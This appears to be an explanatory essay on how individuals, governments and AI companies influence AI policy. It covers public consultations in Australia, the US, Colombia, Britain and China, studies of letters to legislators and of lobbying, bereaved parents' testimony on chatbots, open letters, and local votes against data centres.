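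Tran and colleagues used these results to test law professor Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture. She argues that well-resourced participants can gain control of a regulator through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. If companies were doing this in their AI comments, one might expect them to supply more technical literature than anyone else. They supplied less, so the researchers doubt that public comments alone let industry capture regulators. They add that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

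The evidence against Wagner's theory is weaker than the table suggests. The study compared comments of equal length, which leaves out sheer volume. Volume was half of Wagner's concern, and companies were the largest group of commenters. Citations are also a poor measure of technical information, because a developer may tell an agency something nobody else knows about how its own model behaved in testing without citing anything. The study measured the evidence that commenters supplied, not their influence. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used each citation, and they could not tell whether any of the evidence affected regulators, since many of the dockets had produced no regulation.

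### Three consultations and what governments did with them

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) looked at what three governments did with the answers to their consultations on AI. Australia received 510 submissions on a discussion paper about responsible AI, the United States received 326 on whether developers should release model weights openly, and Colombia received 73 on a national AI roadmap.

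The Australian department gave people two months to respond, from June to August 2023. Of the 447 submissions it published, 161 came from individuals, 106 from firms, 66 from universities and research bodies, 65 from non-profit groups and 30 from business associations. Officials also held a virtual town hall for 345 people and eleven smaller roundtables. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme under which the government had unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to take part.

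When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for public comments, individuals sent 241 of the 326 it received, 81 of them anonymously. The agency had asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. It advertised the request mainly through the Federal Register and speeches at Washington think tanks. Colombia's science ministry allowed just over a week for replies on its draft roadmap. It did not attach the draft to its announcement, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. Academics sent 42 of the 73 replies, and only one respondent was classed as an individual.

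The Australian government responded in the most detail. In January 2024 it published an interim response that linked concerns from the submissions to planned measures, and it set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards for AI. The submissions it took up included those of the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. The US agency reported to the White House in July 2024 but, according to Aaronson and Moreno, did not show how comments had shaped its conclusions. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated public contributions, but the final document kept the draft's structure and content and had no marked changes.

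Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That is hard to dispute for Colombia but seems a little harsh for Australia, given their own account of the expert group. Still, the group's work did not lead to lasting rules. The Australian government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in September 2024, then decided in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to rely mainly on existing law.

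The American case is harder to judge. The agency recommended monitoring open models and advised against restricting them for now, which is close to what many commenters wanted. The commenters may have persuaded officials who didn't record it, or the officials may already have held that view. Aaronson and Moreno's method checks whether a government shows its reasoning, so it can miss influence that officials don't document.

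### Do comments change rules?

Most research on this question concerns American rules on subjects other than AI. One of the best-known studies, *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 federal rules and nearly 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It compared what commenters wanted with how the final rule differed from the proposal. Agencies tended to move toward what business commenters asked for, but not toward what others wanted. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of disproportionate business influence, and Tran and colleagues note that later researchers had access to more data.

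Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a comment, about two-thirds of the time they made no accompanying change to the binding text. They often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will survive in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

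These two findings are compatible because one measures how often agencies make the changes requested and the other measures whom the changes favour. Suppose companies make 24 requests about a draft rule and consumer groups make six. The agency answers all 30, grants ten of the companies' requests and rejects the other 20. Two-thirds of its answers come with no change, as in Love's data, but every change favours business, as Yackee and Yackee would predict.

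*When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with a large economic impact, also found a rate close to Love's: agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but substantive requests did significantly worse. Legal objections drew the most detailed answers but rarely changed the policy, which fits Love's view that agencies write many of their replies for a judge. An overall success rate therefore overstates the influence of comments if many of the successes are small changes to the text.

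Tran and colleagues cite computational studies of large numbers of comments that find at best a weak link between what people request and what final rules contain. This weak link is hard to reconcile with businesses having a strong advantage everywhere. Their advantage may be concentrated in rules that get less public attention, or the software may miss changes that a human reader would notice. A trade association that comments may also have already met the officials, so any influence it had may not have come from the comment.

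The evidence on who loses out is more consistent. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* used a hand-coded random sample of 182 rulemakings and found that community groups directly affected by environmental harm and tribal governments were among the organisations least likely to get the substantive changes they asked for. Rossi and Stack (2023) report that participation is deeply unrepresentative across many fields of regulation, and that in many rulemakings no individual, union, consumer group or environmental group comments.

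Mass campaigns, in which thousands of supporters send an organisation's letter with few or no changes, do little to correct this. Tran and colleagues left these letters out partly because earlier research had found that they have little measurable effect on final rules. The procedure makes this unsurprising, since the agency has to answer an argument only once however many people send it. A campaign might still influence an agency by showing the elected officials who oversee it that voters care. *Policy Influence* investigates this route.

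### The British copyright consultation

Britain's consultation on AI and copyright is probably the clearest recent case of a government dropping an AI policy after people objected. In December 2024 the government set out four options. It could leave the law alone, require AI developers to get licences in all cases, allow them to train on copyright works without permission, or allow such training unless the owner had opted out. It preferred the opt-out.

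The consultation had drawn 11,520 responses when it closed in February 2025. Just under a third used templates circulated by interested organisations. The government promised that people, not AI, would read every response, and about 80 officials did so, according to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). Among online survey respondents, 88% wanted licences in all cases, 7% wanted no change and 3% supported the opt-out. After officials added the preferences of people who responded by email, the figures were 81%, 10% and 3%.

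The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (18 March 2026) announced that the opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and rapid change in the AI sector and abroad. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the government no longer had a preferred option, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026).

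The government left the law as it was and promised more work, although 81% supported the licensing option. Many of those supporters mainly wanted a law requiring developers to disclose what they had trained on. The government offered to develop best practice with industry and left legislation for later. It also declined to extend British copyright law to models trained abroad, because it feared that some developers would withdraw their products. Creators blocked a change they opposed but did not get the one they wanted, which is typical of lobbying.

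Ministers also faced pressure beyond the consultation responses. The government's preference for an opt-out caused a backlash among creative industries and a long fight between the two Houses of Parliament over a data bill, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026). The government ended that fight by agreeing to publish the March report and an economic assessment.

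Some AI developers also disliked the opt-out, because they expected so many owners to use it that the exception would be worth little. The creative industries had also won a similar contest before. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024) recounts that an earlier government consulted in 2021 and decided to let AI developers mine copyright works for any purpose, with no opt-out. It abandoned the plan after what Reed Smith's *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright* describes as intense lobbying. The creative industries have stopped two governments, so their influence extends well beyond their consultation responses. Still, the consultation gave their allies in Parliament a striking number to quote and put the practical objections to an opt-out on record.

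In the same consultation, the government also proposed to end a special form of copyright for works that computers generate without a human author. Most people who responded to that proposal agreed, and in March the government still proposed to remove the protection. Comparing the documents would suggest that those people succeeded, but there is little reason to think they changed anything.

Creators were still waiting for new protections late in 2026. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on digital matters, culture, media and sport, wrote to the creative industries minister. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), she noted that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it planned. She also asked which minister was now responsible for the issue, and when a consultation on digital replicas of people, due that summer, would begin. At the end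 of November, well-known actors signed an open letter asking for a right to object to such replicas (Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026)). In March the government had said only that it would explore such a right.

### China's rules on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final version, which it issued with six other government bodies in July, was much easier on developers. The rules took effect on 15 August.

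| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development as well as public services | No application to research or internal use that offers no service to the public in China |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
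| Security assessment and registration of algorithms | All services to the public | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal output | Retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Correction and a report to the authorities, with no three-month limit |
| Users' identity | Providers must require real identities | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No separate fine |

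Some of these concessions matter less than they appear to. Other Chinese laws still require many online services to check users' identities, and regulators can treat most popular chatbots as able to shape public opinion. The change on accuracy was probably the most useful, because no developer could guarantee that a language model would produce only true statements. Providers must still meet the political demands to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens state power or national unity.

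Chinese legal scholars and people in the industry had publicly criticised several of the stricter clauses, and the final text met many of their objections. This is good evidence that the draft was open to change, but weak evidence that comments changed it. The Cyberspace Administration did not publish the comments or explain its revisions. On 28 April, while the consultation was still open, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI and an environment for innovation. Ministries with a stronger interest in economic growth and technology also agreed to the final rules.

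The Cyberspace Administration approved the text on 23 May, only thirteen days after comments closed. That would have been enough time to soften clauses that critics had already identified, but the leadership's change of emphasis may have mattered more. The two explanations can both be true, since technical objections may have shown officials which clauses to loosen once the leadership wanted them loosened. The critics had also argued about how to regulate AI without disputing the party's authority to control it, and the draft's approach to regulation was the part that changed.

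### Which comments are more likely to count

A comment on a proposed binding rule has the best legal protection, at least in the United States, but it must concern something the agency can still change. A request to amend a definition or remove an unworkable deadline fits within the proposal, while a request for a different kind of regulation may require the agency to start again. The high success rate of requests for clarification supports this, though it also means that the easiest changes to win are often the least important. Someone who wants a fundamentally different rule would do better to reach officials before they write the draft.

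New information probably helps more than another statement of support or opposition. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Officials may not be swayed by what they say they value, but the survey is consistent with the weak results for form letters. More citations may not make a comment more persuasive, however. Tran and colleagues found that companies cite relatively little, and Yackee and Yackee found that business was the group with influence. A company may be able to tell an agency what a rule would cost or whether its engineers could comply, and officials can find that useful even without references.

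Legal arguments in a consultation response seldom change the policy during the comment period, but they can preserve an objection for a later lawsuit. Some courts will not hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency first. This is most useful to someone who can afford to sue or knows an organisation that will.

Large numbers of responses can help to stop a proposal when they come with political support, as in Britain, where creators had allies in Parliament as well as thousands of responses. Without such support, an individual does better to write an original comment than to submit another copy of a template. Trade associations can coordinate many members' comments, but in the quieter dockets that Rossi and Stack describe, a researcher with relevant knowledge may raise the only objection of its kind if nobody else outside the industry has written.

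## What else can an individual outside the AI industry do?

Individuals can write to a legislator, sign a letter, protest, sue or vote on a local measure without waiting for an open consultation, and a few go further and take a job in government. Researchers have studied contact with legislators more carefully than the other methods, because a campaign can contact a randomly chosen group of legislators and compare their votes with those of the rest. None of the main experiments concerned AI.

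### Writing to a legislator

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into groups, and the coalition's supporters emailed only one group. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide to such research by the advocacy organisation 50CAN, reports that the emails raised support on two pivotal votes. In *Contacting your legislator?*, Bergan puts the increase at about 20 percentage points.

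That is a surprisingly large effect for an average of about three emails per legislator, the figure in *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, according to the post, so three emails may be most of what she hears about a bill.

Bergan and his colleague Richard Cole ran a similar experiment in Michigan in 2011, on a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They assigned each of 148 legislators a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office at once. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that legislators assigned any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. A target of 65 calls worked no better than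 a target of 22. Bullying got little press coverage and the parties had no fixed positions on it, so Bergan warns that calls would presumably matter less on a more publicised and polarised issue.

An obscure AI bill in a state legislature is fairly similar to these cases, but a federal bill on frontier models is not. Members of Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. The forum post estimates that changing one outcome takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. For the federal figure, the post scales up for population and then doubles the result because Congress is more prominent, so the figure is only a rough guess, with a stated range of 810,000 to 17 million.

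Sending more messages may not help. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, based on a survey of state legislators, found that volume made no difference on prominent issues and counted against the senders on less prominent ones. Campaigns can now generate extra emails with almost no effort, so legislators can't judge how much voters care by the number they receive. On this account, trust in the sender matters more. A voter with relevant expertise is therefore more likely to influence a state legislator by writing her own letter about a bill few people have noticed than by adding her name to a national campaign.

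### Who gets the meeting

A meeting with a congressional office is harder to get than a reply, and offices grant meetings partly based on who is asking. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, working in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. CREDO recruited about a dozen members in each of 191 House districts, all of whom had given money to political campaigns, then emailed each representative's office to ask for a meeting. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described the members as "local campaign donors", while those to the other 127 described them as "local constituents".

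The label hardly affected whether an office agreed to a meeting (52% did for donors and 57% for constituents), but it greatly affected who attended. Donors met the representative or chief of staff in 12.5% of offices (eight), and constituents in 2.4% (three). Donors met any senior official in 18.8% of offices (twelve), and constituents in 5.5% (seven). These counts are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Kalla and Broockman calculate a probability below 1% that differences this large would arise by chance.

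These donors were not rich people with famous names, as Kalla and Broockman stress in a summary of the work, and the emails did not say that they had given to that representative. Larger donors may well do even better (see *Can election spending change AI policy?*). But the experiment measured access, and Kalla and Broockman caution that it reveals little about policy. Only nine of the 191 representatives went on to co-sponsor the bill, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of those nine had never answered the email.

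### Does policy follow public opinion?

Most Americans want stricter rules on AI than they have. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Pew Research Center found the same year that 58% worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. Opinion elsewhere looks similar. In a 2023 survey of 21 countries, which Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 21% of respondents trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Respondents gave up nothing by answering as they did, and a politician will want to know how many people would change their vote over the issue.

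*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is usually cited for the view that Congress does not reliably do what majorities want. If so, an individual cannot rely on majority opinion alone to change policy. Gilens and Page used data on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, recorded where interest groups stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years. Once they accounted for the views of the affluent and of organised groups, they found that average citizens had "little or no independent influence", while business groups had a good deal.

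Average citizens can lack independent influence and still often get their way, because they and the affluent mostly want the same things. Gilens and Page attribute this to coincidence, which Brian Barry would have called luck.

Critics have asked whether the data can separate the influence of average citizens from that of the affluent. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. He also found that when the middle and the affluent disagreed, each side got its way about equally often. Gilens (2016) replied that the high correlation between the two groups' preferences had not biased the results and that Bashir's simulation was flawed.

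The newest criticism is more basic. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, goes back to Gilens's earlier work on the same data. Across all proposals, greater support from any income group went with a greater chance of adoption. Because the groups agreed so often, Gilens then kept only proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points, and the relationship for poorer people all but vanished. Enns says this restriction produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Invented figures show how:

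| Proposal | Support among the affluent | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the affluent keener) | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| B (the affluent keener) | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| C (the poor keener) | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| D (the poor keener) | 50% | 70% | 30% |

From A to B, and again from C to D, the poor's support rises by 20 points and the chance of adoption by ten. But when all four are taken together, the poor seem to have no influence, because the chance of adoption is 30% where their support is 30% or 70%, and averages 30% where it is 50%.

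The example also shows why Enns's point does not settle the argument. Every number in the last column is five points plus half of affluent support. A government that listened only to the affluent could have produced those numbers, but so could one that weighed both groups equally and gave a ten-point advantage to whatever the affluent liked more. Enns accepts that the data cannot establish which income group policymakers follow, but he finds that policy tracks the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups.

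Researchers still dispute how much of the original conclusion holds. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, an interviewer said that Enns, too, finds proposals more likely to become law when the affluent prefer them. Enns answered that if this is an advantage, it works through a completely different mechanism. In an earlier exchange, Gilens argued in Political Science Now's *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that outcomes match middle-class wishes too rarely to explain why the middle class might be content. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that he had never claimed the middle class was consistently satisfied.

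The claim that ordinary Americans have "virtually no influence" now looks too strong. But the data cover only proposals that pollsters had already asked the public about. They cannot show who keeps a subject off the agenda, and much of the fight over AI has been about whether Congress votes at all.

### Parents who testified about chatbots

A few bereaved parents have probably changed American AI law more than any petition. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company that October. Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, and Garcia testified for it in Sacramento. That August, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam,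 who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT.

Garcia, Matthew Raine and an anonymous mother from Texas testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Padilla's bill on 13 October. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, to remind users they know are minors to take breaks, and to make clear that the chatbot is not human where users might be misled. People harmed by a violation can sue. Two weeks later, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

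California's legislature passed its bill before the Senate hearing, so the testimony in Washington cannot have led to its passage, though Garcia's lawsuit and her testimony in Sacramento might have. Character.AI was facing several lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry as well as the new bill. On the day Newsom signed Padilla's bill, he vetoed a stricter one because he thought it might amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. The parents were most successful when they asked for safeguards that companies could add without giving up the product.

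Unlike most people worried about AI, each of them could describe a specific death, name the product and propose a remedy narrow enough for one bill. Protecting children also appeals to both parties. Someone who wants to testify about a catastrophe that has not happened must get invited, then persuade legislators that it could happen, against companies with more experts.

State legislatures are often more open. New Hampshire lets anyone register an opinion online before a House hearing, but Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* suggests these opinions may have little effect on votes. The group's staff have heard legislators say that their colleagues disregard online submissions. The House rejected a bill that would have required committees to report how public comments affected their recommendations.

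The parents' lawsuits gave legislators sworn accounts and put companies at financial risk. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with her and several other families. The settlements spared the families a trial, but they also meant that no appeals court would decide in these cases who is liable when a chatbot harms a child. Someone who sues to set a precedent may have to turn down a settlement.

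### Four open letters

Anyone can sign an open letter in about a minute. Four open letters on advanced AI have drawn unusually eminent signatories. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, organised the 2023 statement on extinction. It also promoted *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

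| Letter | Prominent signatories | What it asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk; more than 30,000 in all | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if companies refused | No leading company announced a pause and no government imposed one |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority; no specific policy | Leaders cited it; Britain held an international summit that November |
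| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry; more than 100,000 in all | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No US ban by late 2026 |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker, Oliver Hart, Max Tegmark | That people reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | The share sale went ahead |

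In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was correcting a claim in an early version of the pause letter, but a researcher could easily read his statement as partial compliance and wrongly conclude that the letter had influenced OpenAI.

The evidence of influence is strongest for the extinction statement. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September, and the British summit covered several of its concerns. But Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had discussed such risks with the heads of the same three AI companies six days before the statement came out, so they would have had his attention without it. The statement probably made the subject respectable for politicians who had no such meetings, though that effect is very hard to measure.

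The statement was also too brief to commit its signatories to anything, which is why company executives could sign it. The superintelligence statement called for a halt to something their companies were doing, and the heads of those companies did not sign. Its organisers published a survey alongside it in which 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or should never be built. A year later, Senator Hickenlooper suggested a related idea, a ban on recursive self-improvement, but no evidence links his suggestion to the statement.

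*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that it warns could escape human control, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition". They include people who want AI development to stop and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go faster (Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) uses his online name, Beff Jezos). They agreed on a complaint about one company but would be unlikely to agree on a law. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, the Associated Press reported, though share prices are little guide to policy. After three weeks, it is too soon to judge whether any official will use the criticism.

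A less famous letter probably had more leverage because it went to people who could act on it. In April 2025, more than 30 legal scholars, AI researchers, former OpenAI employees and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's plan to remove its charity from control of the business. The letter gave them arguments for using their legal power over the decision. Two weeks later, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the charity would stay in control. The attorneys general had already been examining the plan, so the letter was at most one reason for the change.

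### Protests and local votes

Protests about advanced AI have been small so far. In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to demand a halt to the race for more powerful AI, and neither company stopped. Larger protests can affect policy. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compared US districts where it rained on the day of the conservative Tea Party's rallies in April 2009 with districts where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to politics. In the dry districts, Republicans won more votes in 2010 and representatives voted more conservatively. The rallies seem to have worked by recruiting activists who stayed involved, and a small protest outside a company's office is less likely to do that.

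Opponents of data centres, the large buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI, have built a movement of that kind. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and opponents won 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of ten states involved, while *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts thirteen. In Ohio a volunteer group, Conserve Ohio, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won all ten, several with more than 70% of the vote.

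These votes are binding on the towns that hold them, unlike letters or polls. A few dozen organisers can collect signatures in a small town, and only residents can vote, however much a company has spent on national politics. The AI industry's campaign groups spent $79 million on congressional races that year, on both sides of the regulation debate (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

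Local votes against data centers do not easily translate into national policy on AI. The voters were mostly worried about electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) and about pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Congress could answer those worries by making companies pay for their own power plants, while leaving AI models unregulated. A developer that loses in one Ohio town can also look for land in the next county or another state. The 41 places that held votes are a poor sample of the country, since people tend to organise a vote where opposition is already strong. The United States also has no national referendum in which the same majority could bind Congress.

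Local votes can still affect national policy if politicians notice them. The next governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in data centre construction, and Democrats won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity companies. A few large states acting together could slow the growth of computing power nationwide, whatever federal law allowed. Ruddock cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters that year were also thinking about prices and the president. In Congress, Senator Edward Markey promised that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Subpoenas would give the industry's opponents new information, but a committee investigating electricity bills may never ask how a company tests its models.

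### Taking a job in government

Legislators can find the same information more persuasive when it comes from inside the legislature. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, prepared briefings on sixteen veterans' bills in a southern state legislature. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues and knew many of the legislators gave the briefings to some of them in person. A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefings to others. The staffer's briefings raised co-sponsorship of the bills by about four percentage points. The veteran's briefings had no detectable effect, although he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

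In three further experiments in a northern state, a college's lobbyist and the head of a trade association sent legislators information on education funding, but this also had no effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and may find nonpartisan staff more credible. One or two contacts are a weak test of lobbying, which usually depends on long relationships, but the campaigner and the staffer did provide the same information. For someone with technical knowledge, a junior post in a legislator's office may do more to influence policy than years of writing to that office. Fellowships such as TechCongress place technologists in congressional offices.

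Senior advisers can have far more effect, though the evidence comes from individual careers. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 arguing that companies should slow the race to build "God-like AI". Two months later the government appointed him to lead a new AI taskforce with £100 million to spend. The taskforce became what is now the AI Security Institute. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who wrote a newsletter on AI, joined the White House science office in April 2025. Thousands of people had commented on the AI action plan, but Ball became one of its principal drafters. He left that August, soon after the plan was published.

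There are few such posts, and the government chooses people partly because it already likes their views. Hogarth's warnings suited a prime minister who wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and Ball's scepticism about heavy regulation suited Trump's White House. People who disagree with the president on the main question will rarely get the job, but an adviser who shares the president's view can have a lot of influence over the details. An institution the adviser builds may also outlast the appointment. Hogarth's institute survived the change of government in 2024, though with a new name and a narrower focus on security.

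## What do AI companies gain by lobbying?

AI companies can pay staff to talk to officials all year, so they don't have to rely on a government appointing their people. Lobbying reliably gets them heard and sometimes wins them a specific clause or exemption. The evidence that it changes the main direction of policy is weaker, partly because the companies often want governments to leave things as they are.

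### What one company's lobbying consists of

Much of AI companies' lobbying takes place in meetings. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy specialists in early 2024, who described private meetings, panels and salon dinners. One said that members of Congress feel they have to see lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Export controls were among the subjects they discussed. The Treasury later helped direct the November rule on chip exports, but US disclosure forms can't show whether those meetings affected it. The forms name the agencies a lobbyist contacted but leave out the individual officials and what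 the lobbyist asked them for.

A company can also supply wording for a law. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. *TIME* obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023, the month the European Parliament approved a version of the Act that did not classify such systems that way. Microsoft and Google had argued for the same change, so OpenAI's paper may have made little difference. Sam Altman had just toured the world calling for AI regulation when the story appeared. Wei and colleagues likewise report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

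Companies sometimes lobby for a single clause in a bill about something else. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) accuses Meta of trying to insert a clause into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from child-safety claims. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, and Meta would presumably describe the clause differently.

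Officials also benefit from these contacts, because many need someone to explain the technology. A software industry lobbyist told Axios, for *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*, that demand for education about AI had "shot through the roof". A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials who used to work on preventing cybercrime. In a hearing, the former officials mixed useful information with points that suited the company. The staffer also said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials do.

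Former officials bring companies contacts as well as expertise. A top aide to Chuck Schumer left to become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's closed AI forums. In France, the former digital minister Cédric O helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it. Some of this work never appears in lobbying records. A former chairman of the US energy regulator runs a consulting firm that represents data centre companies in the rule-making of a regional electricity market. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026) points out that this doesn't count as lobbying.

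Companies also pay for research and support think tanks, whose work officials may regard as more neutral than a lobbyist's briefing. In a 2024 article, seventeen researchers asked governments to require a high standard of evidence before committing to strong measures on AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI businesses. The article later added a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Casper and colleagues reject the article's conclusion, so they had a reason to look for such ties, but anyone can check the affiliations. It is harder to establish whether money changed anyone's opinion. The former staffer thought companies mostly find researchers who already agree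 with them and help them get heard.

The heads of the largest companies don't need most of this. By mid-2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen sat on a White House advisory council. Issue One also says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing planned for July.

### What the spending figures count

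Outside lobbying firms in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That figure includes a firm's whole fee from any filing that mentions AI or one of several dozen related terms, such as robotics or smart glasses. Firms don't have to divide their fees by subject, so some of the money paid for work on taxes or trade. But the figure leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbyists and on advice that no one has to disclose. The head of one AI defence company told Bloomberg Government that he pays a lobbying firm for help with messaging, and that the firm doesn't register as his lobbyist for this work.

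Some of the money came from organizations other than AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million.

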